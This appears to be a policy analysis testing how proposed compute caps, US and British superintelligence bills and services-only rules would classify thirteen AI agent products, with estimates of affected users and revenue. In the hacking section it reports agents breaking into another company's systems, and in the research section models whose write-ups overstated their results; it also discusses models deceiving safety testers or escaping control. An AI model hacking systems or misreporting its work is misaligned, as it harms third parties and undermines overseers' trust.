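With a computing limit, officials can count operations instead of judging whether a system is intelligent. The count would include the computing behind any other AI models that supplied training data, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by training a small model on a large one's output. But the limit would apply regardless of autonomy, so it could ban a chatbot and permit a smaller agent.

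Most present uses fall well below the running cap of 10²⁰ operations per second. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text at human speed. At that rate, the 950 Claude agents that searched DNA databases would together have used about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the cap. Systems that reason for longer come closer to the cap. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each of a set of puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To solve them as fast as a person, o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second, the entire cap.

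Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for general models, then after two and a half years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁸ today. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Aguirre concedes that the caps will become harder to maintain and may have to come down, and presents the plan as a way to gain time.

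### Scores and verdicts

Only the verdict that compares products with an expert follows the proposal as written. The intelligence scores assume that each product runs on a leading model. All thirteen products are rated high compared with an average worker and unclear compared with an expert.

| Product | Autonomy | Generality | Verdict against an average worker | Verdict against an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
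| Devin | High: finishes software jobs alone | High: command line and browser | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Claude Code | High: long runs without approval | High: command line on the user's computer | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Codex | High: long runs in the cloud | High: can also control other programs | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Copilot's coding agent | High: works alone until it proposes a change | Unclear: one kind of result | Unclear | Unclear |
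| Cursor, now Grok Build | High: can run many agents at once | High: command line | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | High: customers can easily add a loop | High: almost any program with a screen | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | High: many steps between confirmations | High: almost any web task | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Comet | High: few chances to intervene | High: almost any web task | Prohibited | Unclear |
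| Deep research | High: runs the whole search alone | High: any subject | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Kosmos | High: up to twelve hours alone | Unclear: many sciences, few kinds of work | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dots | High: can start work unprompted | High: errands across many accounts | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Muse | High: can start work unprompted | High: errands and long-term goals | Prohibited | Unclear |
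| OpenClaw | High: checks for work on a timer | High: whatever the user's machine can reach | Prohibited | Unclear |
| Control: code autocomplete | Low: waits for the programmer | Low: only suggests code | Permitted | Permitted |
| Control: chatbot without tools, 2022 model | Low: only writes text | High: any subject | Permitted | Permitted |
| Control: chatbot without tools, current model | Unclear: a programmer could easily add tools | High: any subject | Unclear | Unclear |

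## What would the superintelligence bills in the United States and Britain catch?

The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would probably catch the five coding agents in the test sample. None of them is superintelligent, but the bill also prohibits any system with one of six precursor traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It is unclear whether the bill would catch the other eight products. The British bill would catch nothing on sale today if "superintelligent" has its usual meaning. A third bill, S. 2938 in the US Senate, would make developers submit advanced systems for testing but would not ban them.

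Whether a system falls under any of the three bills depends mainly on what it can do. Under S. 5493, a chatbot that only answers questions could be illegal because it runs on a leading model, while a weak agent that worked unattended all night would be legal.

### How the definition changed in September

The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 and the bill they introduced on 23 September. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

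Suppose a regulator lists 100 kinds of mental work, and a model equals people at 60, beats them at 30 and does worse at 10. The model is superintelligent under the summary, because it matches or exceeds people at 90 kinds of work, but not under the bill, because it beats them at only 30.

The difference between the summary and the bill matters for at least one model on the market. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If AGI means AI about as able as a person, Astra as Brockman described it would be illegal under the summary but not under the bill. However, OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the bill's wording. A prosecutor could cite that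 definition alongside Brockman's statement to argue that the bill covers Astra. But Brockman had a product to sell, and Epoch AI's attempt to hand its staff's work to Astra is better evidence of what the model can do. It suggests that Astra doesn't outperform people at most things.

As in Aguirre's proposal, the comparison also needs a standard for human performance. Leading models probably beat an average adult at most tasks that consist of reading and writing, but they don't beat the best experts at most tasks of any kind. A court would probably be reluctant to choose the average adult. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a chemical weapons statute didn't apply to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle. The statute's definition literally covered the act, but nobody would ordinarily call it chemical warfare. A judge could likewise decline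 to call a bug-fixing program superintelligent, even if it met a bill's literal definition.

The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example in their summary. "Undermining" is vague and might describe a well-run disinformation campaign, but there is no good evidence that any product in the sample could disempower humanity. The definition by itself therefore covers none of the thirteen products.

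### The pause on advanced AI

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a hundredth of the training cap in Aguirre's plan. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Most government departments always have some vacancies, so the pause could be very long if the staffing condition is taken literally.

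A pause on development would not by itself take products off the market. Codex could presumably keep running on Astra, but OpenAI could not train a successor to Astra. It is less clear whether the pause would stop a company from improving the harness around an existing model. If "AI system" includes the harness, a new version of Claude Code might count as development even if its model hadn't changed.

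After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before they start and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. The word "sells" could extend the charter requirement to companies such as Cognition and GitHub, which build agents around models that other companies train.

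### The precursor traits

The part of the bill that reaches today's products is a separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Schlangen and Roll Call between them describe these five:

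- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the traits, and deployment includes use inside a company as well as release to the public.

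These verbs cover many people and companies outside the laboratories. A venture capital firm that invests in a coding startup funds a system. An employer that gives Codex to its programmers may be deploying one. A customer of Claude Code doesn't obviously possess the model, which stays on the company's servers, but a person who runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model may have the whole system on a home computer.

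The penalties could include up to 20 years in prison for individuals in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The sponsors' summary compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, it proposes the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains as forced dissolution.

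Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. This makes the vague traits riskier for developers. An engineer who honestly believed that a coding agent was legal might still be guilty if they had read a report suggesting that it greatly sped up AI research.

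### Do current models greatly accelerate AI research?

METR published such a report in early November. According to Schlangen, METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the rate without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5. AI therefore made progress between 1.33 and 2 times as fast, so improvement that would take a year without AI would take six to nine months.

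People could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly". Most companies would be delighted to get a year's research done in nine months, but a judge who thought of superintelligence as a sudden, very large increase in ability might expect far more than a doubling. The measurement also covers well-specified tasks, so the effect on research as a whole could be smaller.

A second piece of evidence is about choosing experiments, which people often consider the part of research that needs good judgement. In *TasteVal*, an October 2026 study, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. They compared each result with the best attempt among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, so it could learn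 from $10,000 of experiments what would cost an expert $23,000.

That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, a model would go from matching the best expert to being 2.3 times as efficient in less than four months. A legal product could become illegal under this trait from one quarterly update to the next.

Models performed much worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October, it gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to develop a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so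 their results are weak evidence about invention.

These findings are compatible, because a model can be excellent at choosing the next experiment on a given question and writing the code for it, yet poor at coming up with new ideas. Epoch's results are a good reason to think that no current product can automate the whole process of AI research. But a system that does most of the routine work and leaves the inventing to people could still greatly accelerate the process, which the statute also covers.

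On balance, coding agents with leading models have this trait, because AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and fixing whatever breaks, and these products do all of that for anyone who asks. It is reasonable to argue that "greatly" requires a bigger effect than METR found, but a company facing dissolution would be unwise to rely on that argument.

The evidence is weaker for the rest of the sample. Kosmos can analyse data from a machine-learning experiment like any other dataset, deep research can review the literature, and Comet could fill in the form to rent computers. These abilities help a researcher, but nobody has shown that they help greatly.

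### Hacking, weapons and deception

The sponsors cite several recent events as reasons for the bill. Their best-known example of hacking is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which is decent evidence that some models are able to hack. Products that use related models may rarely or never do so, because their makers train them to stay within limits and add filters. This restraint is no defence if the law covers what a system is able to do, but if a system must "display" the ability, as Schlangen puts it, a product that always refuses to attack computers might be legal.

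Even then, defensive products would be hard to classify. Codex Security Cloud, for example, scans code for weaknesses so that the code's owners can fix them, but an attacker could also use the list of weaknesses it produces.

An AI can have the weapons trait without being an agent. A chatbot could provide "uplift" by explaining a difficult laboratory step to a trained biologist, who would then do everything by hand. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentions in its 3 September press release that people have recently used AI to create new viruses. By contrast, Comet's ability to fill a shopping basket is of little use in designing a weapon. Almost any good reference work gives a beginner some uplift, so a regulator would have to decide how much uplift to allow.

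Deception is potentially the widest trait on the list. Any language model can write a false sentence that somebody might believe, as ChatGPT could at its release in 2022, and a poker program that bluffs deceives the other players. Read this broadly, a ban on the trait would cover nearly every product in the sample and both chatbot controls. A court could avoid that result by relying on the words "could lead to", because the ability to bluff at cards doesn't lead to superintelligence, but the ability to mislead the people who test a model for danger might. The verdicts below are based on this narrower reading.

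A product can modify its own functions in several senses. In the strongest sense, a model rewrites the numbers that make up its own network, and no product in the sample is known to do this in ordinary use. In a weaker sense, an agent saves a new skill or changes its own settings, as persistent agents may do when they learn how their users like to work. Codex falls somewhere in between, because OpenAI publishes the source code of its command-line program, and a programmer can ask Codex to rewrite part of its own harness and then start the new version. The product would then have changed one of its own functions, though not its model.

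It is also somewhat unclear how the bill treats this trait. Stan describes it as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds like a duty to monitor, while Roll Call lists it among the traits the bill would ban. If it is only a warning sign, products that save skills are much less likely to be banned.

### Does the sponsors' own account make current AI illegal?

Schlangen argues that it does. The bill's sponsors wrote in the accompanying press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are precursor traits, so if the sponsors are right, their bill outlaws what the leading laboratories are developing now. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether METR's doubling is "great", but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier to dispute.

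The bill bans superintelligence, and it separately bans precursors to stop systems that are not yet superintelligent. The fact that no product on sale meets the definition of superintelligence therefore doesn't answer the objection.

A better reply is that the bill would let chartered companies build and sell advanced AI once the pause ends. If a precursor trait made every advanced model illegal, the department would have nothing to charter, and courts avoid readings that make a large part of a statute pointless. They also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

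The sponsors' summary suggests how the two parts could fit together. The new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" from frontier systems and the destruction of superintelligent ones. A company could get a charter for a model after removing its ability to hack or help with weapons. This seems feasible for weapons, because few customers would miss that knowledge, but it is far less feasible for AI research. A model that can debug a payment system can usually debug a training run, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have trouble removing one skill while leaving the other.

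Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But he was talking about the pause, and he went on to single out the ban on precursor traits. Earlier that month he had said that there were already models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should immediately ban them. In the interview that Fortune carried, Sanders asked whether people want a superintelligence that could act independently "when it becomes smarter than human beings". The sponsors therefore seem to think that uncontrollable models already exist and that superintelligence is still to come, and they want to ban both.

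A press release is weak evidence in court, and its writers had a reason to make current AI sound alarming. A prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular system can do. But Schlangen's argument is sound for coding agents, because the research trait fits them even without the press release. It is less convincing for a browser assistant or a shopping agent, unless a court judges the model instead of the product.

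Some supporters of the bill may not object to this result. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with confronting the problem but wanted "a more measured approach". One such approach would replace "greatly" with a number. If the law applied only to systems that at least double the pace of research, only the very top of the range implied by METR's estimate would reach the threshold. If the threshold were 1.25 times, Anthropic's models would clearly exceed it.

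Casar has since proposed a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it could attract some Republicans in the new Congress. It could also spare the products in the sample if it banned the activity instead of the ability, because the ban could then apply to a laboratory without covering a programmer fixing an export button. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which, Schlangen notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A short bill that included the first precursor trait would have the same problem as the long one.

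### Why a chatbot could be illegal and an agent legal

An agent running on a small model from a few years ago could check a shop's inbox every half hour, sort the orders and send a standard reply for a year without a new instruction. It would fail the bounded-task criterion, act without approval and exceed a step cap of 1,000 within weeks. It would still be legal under S. 5493, because a model that weak would not accelerate AI research or help to design a weapon.

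A current leading model with every tool switched off can't run code or send a message. But a researcher can describe a problem to it, ask which experiment to try next, run that experiment and type in the result. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the model being tested had much the same job, with a coding agent in the researcher's place. If good advice about experiments greatly accelerates research, this chatbot has the first precursor trait, even though it is one of the controls that a services-only rule ought to permit.

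S. 5493 is even harder to reconcile with Drexler's version of AI services, because the first trait covers both a research process made of many services and a single agent that rewrites itself. A narrow service that only designed better training methods, and stopped after each one, would be among the clearest violations of the bill.

Someone mainly worried about loss of control has reasons to prefer a rule based on ability. The inbox agent is harmless however long it runs, so a step cap or an approval rule would interfere with it for no benefit. A very capable model is dangerous even in a chatbot, because anyone who gets hold of it can add an agent loop. Ability is also harder to disguise than autonomy, which a user can switch on with one setting.

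The drawback is that ability is a property of the model. If a court judged the model alone, one finding against Astra would affect every product that uses it, as under the ban on long-term planning agents. A company could keep those products on sale by switching to a weaker model, so its customers would still have agents, though less capable ones.

### Testing without a ban

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025, a year before Sanders and Casar's bill. Its definition of superintelligence includes operating autonomously for long periods, which is closer to the ordinary idea of an agent than anything in S. 5493. OpenClaw, Dots and Muse come closest to meeting that part. But autonomy is only one part of the definition, and meeting all of it would not make a product illegal.

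The bill would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to give Congress "data-driven options for managing emerging risks", according to the text on congress.wiki. Developers of advanced systems could not deploy them without complying with the programme, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, which would put most startups out of business, though a company of Meta's size could afford it.

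The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed the bill. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, developers would have to disclose essentially all information about a system and how they created it. Evaluators would look for signs that a system could escape control, serve as a weapon, threaten critical infrastructure or scheme against the people in charge of it. They would also judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence.

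These powers would fill many of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in the AI Agent Index, at least for the government. A regulator could learn when an agent stops, whom it asks and what it can do with its safeguards removed. Several verdicts in the test are "unclear" because nobody outside the company has that information.

Besides requiring tests, the bill would provide developers with formal risk reports, and the department would use its results to help create standards and licensing procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would have to propose options for oversight, "including potential nationalization". Congress would still have to act on them. In practice, the bill would cause some delay and a lot of paperwork for the agents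 in this sample.

### The British bill

Like S. 5493, ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is a ban, and its effect on products depends on how a court interprets "superintelligent". According to Roll Call, the term usually means theoretical AI that surpasses both current models and AGI, which is also theoretical and would equal human reasoning. In that sense, the British bill would cover none of the thirteen products in the sample, almost by definition, because they all run on current models.

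A statute couldn't keep that meaning for long, because "current models" will be different ones next year. The definition would have to depend on the part about surpassing human reasoning, and British judges would then have the same trouble as American ones deciding which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. A ban on operating such systems would also matter more in Britain than a ban on developing them, because few if any of the products in the sample come from British companies, but people in Britain use many of them every day.

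### Verdicts and status

The verdicts on S. 5493 treat each product, the model together with its harness, as the system and assume it runs on a leading model. A product counts as prohibited if it probably has at least one precursor trait in ordinary use. Five products are prohibited and eight are unclear.

| Product | Trait most likely to catch it | Verdict under S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Accelerating AI research | Prohibited |
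| Claude Code | Accelerating AI research | Prohibited |
| Codex | Accelerating AI research; changing its own functions | Prohibited |
| Copilot's coding agent | Accelerating AI research | Prohibited |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | Accelerating AI research | Prohibited |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Depends on the customer | Unclear |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | Accelerating AI research, if the model alone counts | Unclear |
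| Comet | Deception or hacking, if the model alone counts | Unclear |
| Deep research | Accelerating AI research or help with weapons | Unclear |
| Kosmos | Accelerating AI research | Unclear |
| Dots | Changing its own functions | Unclear |
| Muse | Changing its own functions | Unclear |
| OpenClaw | Depends on the model its user chooses | Unclear |
| Control: code autocomplete | None | Permitted |
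| Control: chatbot without tools, 2022 model | None, if "deceive" has a narrow meaning | Permitted |
| Control: chatbot without tools, current model | Accelerating AI research or help with weapons | Unclear |

None of the three bills is law. Fortune considered S. 5493 unlikely to pass when it appeared, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors for the older bill, one from each party. American bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

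| Bill | Main effect | Verdicts on the 13 products | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Bans superintelligence and precursor traits; pauses advanced AI | 5 prohibited, 8 unclear | Introduced 23 September 2026; not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Requires testing and disclosure before deployment | 13 permitted, if developers comply | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025; not passed |
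| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Britain) | Bans developing, deploying and operating superintelligence | 13 permitted, on the usual meaning of the word | Private member's bill without government support; not passed |

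## How much of the market would a services-only rule prohibit?

A lenient services-only rule would prohibit about a quarter of the products in the test sample, and a strict one would prohibit all of them. Even the strict rule would affect only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, because few of them use its agents. It might affect about half of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, but that figure is partly guesswork because the companies sell agents and chatbots together.

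### The verdicts in one grid

In the grid, P means permitted, X prohibited and ? unclear. The approval column shows the verdict on each product's default or recommended setting. "Worker" and "Expert" are the two human standards for Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The British bill and S. 2938 have no columns because every product in the sample could stay on sale under both.

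| Product | Bounded task | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Approval | Long-term planning | Worker | Expert | S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | P | X | ? | P | ? | P | X | ? | X |
| Claude Code | P | X | ? | P | X | P | X | ? | X |
| Codex | P | X | ? | P | ? | P | X | ? | X |
| Copilot's coding agent | P | X | ? | P | ? | P | ? | ? | X |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | P | X | ? | P | ? | P | X | ? | X |
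| Computer use (Anthropic) | ? | X | ? | ? | ? | ? | X | ? | ? |
| Operator and ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work | P | X | P | P | ? | P | X | ? | ? |
| Comet | P | X | P | P | ? | P | X | ? | ? |
| Deep research | P | X | ? | P | ? | P | X | ? | ? |
| Kosmos | P | X | X | X | ? | P | ? | ? | ? |
| Dots | X | X | X | ? | ? | ? | X | ? | ? |
| Muse | X | X | X | ? | ? | ? | X | ? | ? |
| OpenClaw | X | X | X | ? | X | ? | X | ? | ? |
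| Control: code autocomplete | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Control: chatbot without tools, 2022 model | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Control: chatbot without tools, current model | P | P | P | P | P | P | ? | ? | ? |

Without the controls, the grid has 117 verdicts, of which 50 are unclear, 39 are prohibited and 28 are permitted. The 10-step cap is the only criterion that gives a definite verdict for every product, and that verdict is the same for all of them.

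### Counting products

The prohibited share is the total weight of the prohibited products divided by the total weight of all thirteen. The simplest choice is to give each product a weight of one. The bounded-task criterion then prohibits 3 of 13, or 23%. Counting its one unclear product as prohibited makes that 4 of 13, or 31%. The same calculation for every criterion gives these shares:

| Criterion | Prohibited | Unclear | Low share | High share |
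|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | 3 | 1 | 23% | 31% |
| Cap of 10 steps | 13 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Cap of 100 steps | 4 | 7 | 31% | 85% |
| Cap of 1,000 steps | 1 | 4 | 8% | 38% |
| Human approval | 2 | 11 | 15% | 100% |
| Long-term planning | 0 | 4 | 0% | 31% |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence: average worker | 11 | 2 | 85% | 100% |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence: expert | 0 | 13 | 0% | 100% |
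| S. 5493 | 5 | 8 | 38% | 100% |

This section compares the effects of three rules on users and revenue. The lenient rule permits any product with a bounded task. The middle rule requires a person to approve actions with serious effects outside the product's own workspace. The strict rule caps autonomous runs at 10 tool calls.

The middle rule is narrower than the approval criterion in the grid, which didn't specify whether a person has to decide everything or only the important things. Devin, Codex, Copilot's agent, deep research and Kosmos would be legal under it, because their work stays in a workspace or a report until a person releases it. Claude Code and OpenClaw would still be illegal in the modes their makers ship or recommend, where a program can approve a risky action. The status of the other six remains unclear, because approval depends on the user's settings, the customer's code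 or the model's judgement of what is risky. The middle rule therefore prohibits between 2 and 8 of the 13 products, or 15% to 62%.

A count of products is a crude measure of a market. It gives Kosmos, a specialist tool for scientists, the same weight as Codex. The share prohibited also depends on how many products of each kind are in the sample. With one coding agent instead of five, the lenient rule would prohibit 3 of 9 products, or 33%.

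### Counting users

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. By October, more than 40 million people a week were using Codex or ChatGPT Work, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). That is about 4% of ChatGPT's users.

Most of the persistent agents are too new to have a settled count of weekly users. The calculation uses an assumed 10 million users for Dots, Muse and OpenClaw combined. It counts these people as ChatGPT users too, so the total stays at 1 billion. Each additional 10 million users would add one percentage point to the result.

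The lenient rule prohibits only the persistent agents, so its share is 10 million out of 1 billion, or 1%. The strict rule also prohibits Codex and ChatGPT Work, which brings the total to 50 million, or 5%. For the middle rule, the low figure is under 1%, because it includes only OpenClaw's part of the 10 million. The high figure is 5%, though it should be somewhat lower because the middle rule permits Codex. OpenAI publishes only a combined number for Codex and ChatGPT Work.

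These figures leave out Claude Code. Sacra reports that Anthropic has about 40 million customers who each spent less than $100,000 over the past year. If all of them used Claude Code, the strict rule would affect 90 million people out of 1.04 billion, or 9%. The true figure must be lower, because many of those customers only chat.

OpenAI's numbers have problems too. In July, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that the company had not explained what made a user "active", or how many of the new users were existing ChatGPT customers trying an agent feature for the first time. OpenAI also gave everyone a fresh usage allowance each time it reached another million users, which encouraged people to try the agents.

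The share is also growing fast. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number above 5 million at the start of June, or about 0.5% of ChatGPT's users. Part of the increase since then comes from adding ChatGPT Work to the count.

This assumes that a court would separate the agents from the chatbot. OpenAI now offers both in the same app, and if a court treated ChatGPT as a single product, a ban on any of its features would affect all 1 billion users. The lenient rule could also affect all of them, since Dots are part of ChatGPT.

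### Counting revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI told investors it had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). The calculation uses their combined $27 billion as the market and leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, whose AI sales are part of much larger businesses.

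Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). If it stayed at that level, Claude Code earned about $3.5 billion in the quarter. The real figure is probably higher because the product was still growing in August, though more slowly than in spring.

The remaining $13.5 billion of Anthropic's revenue is hard to classify. In the first nine months of the year, 79% of the company's revenue came from metered usage and 21% from subscriptions, according to Sacra. A customer with a metered account might be running a translation program or an agent that runs continuously. Anthropic bills both by the token, so a regulator couldn't tell from the invoice which one the customer was running.

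Subscriptions are no easier, because one payment covers both kinds of product. In September, Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The company told investors that users can now move from a simple question to multi-step tasks "in the same conversation" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

Suppose someone with a $20 subscription asks a chatbot 90 questions in a month and gives an agent 10 coding jobs. By number of requests, agents account for 10% of the use, or $2. But if each question takes 1,500 tokens and each job takes 2.7 million, agents account for 99.5% of the tokens, or $19.90. A company could defend either figure in its accounts. Adding up the revenue of every plan that includes an agent would count the full $20, and counting it again as chatbot revenue would double the apparent size of the market.

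*OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the quarter, and attributes this to coding agents, ChatGPT Work and a new model. Business revenue was therefore about $5 billion, some of which paid for ordinary chat. The other $5 billion came from consumers and counts as permitted here because most consumers only chat, although some also use Codex.

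| Revenue, July to September 2026 | Amount | Lenient rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $3.5 billion (estimate) | Permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Rest of Anthropic | $13.5 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, business customers | About $5 billion | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, consumers | About $5 billion | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
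| Low share | | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| High share | | 69% | 81% | 81% |

The high figure for the lenient rule, for example, is $18.5 billion of unclear revenue divided by $27 billion. The true shares are probably well inside these ranges. If a tenth of the unclear revenue comes from agents with no end date, the lenient rule would prohibit 7% of the market. If a quarter comes from agents that take risky actions without a person's approval, the middle rule would prohibit 30%. If half comes from agents that need more than 10 steps, the strict rule would prohibit 47%. The tenth, quarter and half are guesses, but they are more realistic than assuming that all or none of Anthropic's other customers run illegal agents.

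| Rule | Share of products | Share of users | Share of revenue | Revenue share with the guesses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: bounded tasks | 23% to 31% | About 1% | 0% to 69% | 7% |
| Middle: approval of risky actions | 15% to 62% | Under 1% to 5% | 13% to 81% | 30% |
| Strict: cap of 10 steps | 100% | About 5% | 13% to 81% | 47% |

At the latest rates, the strict rule would threaten roughly $60 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). There is some reason to doubt annualized figures, though. Blake reports that a revision lowered OpenAI's from about $70 billion to $50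 billion, partly because of a change in accounting. That drop is larger than Claude Code's annualized revenue in June.

The strict rule would affect a much larger share of revenue than of users because a small number of businesses provide most of the revenue. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers brought in $26.1 billion for Anthropic over the past year, or 74% of its revenue. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for each of the 40 million smaller customers. Most people who use AI would therefore not notice a ban on agents, but it would be very expensive for some companies.

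The totals leave out Cognition, GitHub and other companies that build products on these models, because including them would count some money twice. If a programmer pays $20 for a coding agent and its maker pays Anthropic $12 of that for tokens, the two companies' revenues add up to $32, although the programmer spent only $20. The estimate assumes that developers don't get around the rule by splitting one agent's work among several permitted services.

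S. 5493 could have a much larger effect than any of the three rules. If a court judged the model alone, a finding that Anthropic's models greatly accelerate AI research would put the company's entire $17 billion at risk, including what it earns from chat. Anthropic has made such a finding more likely by publishing a statement that a prosecutor could cite. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a new warning in the company's prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

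### What would products have to give up?

Some of the prohibited products would need only different settings to comply. Claude Code would satisfy the middle rule if Anthropic made manual mode the default again and removed the modes that let a program approve risky actions. OpenClaw has a mode that prompts a person about commands outside an approved list, but no company could make OpenClaw's users choose it.

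Dots and Muse could satisfy the lenient rule if every assignment had an end date and a budget. A user could still have a dot watch the internet bill until 31 December. But OpenAI would have to switch off the work that dots start unprompted, so the dot that noticed a television selling for $300 less would not have looked. Users would lose the help they didn't know to ask for, which is much of the reason to have a persistent agent.

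Under the strict rule, the average coding session, which makes 111 tool calls, would stop 11 times to wait for a person. A programmer at the keyboard could press a key to continue each time, but a job left to run overnight would stop within minutes and wait until morning. Even with a cap of 100, a twelve-hour Kosmos run would stop at least 14 times, or about every 50 minutes.

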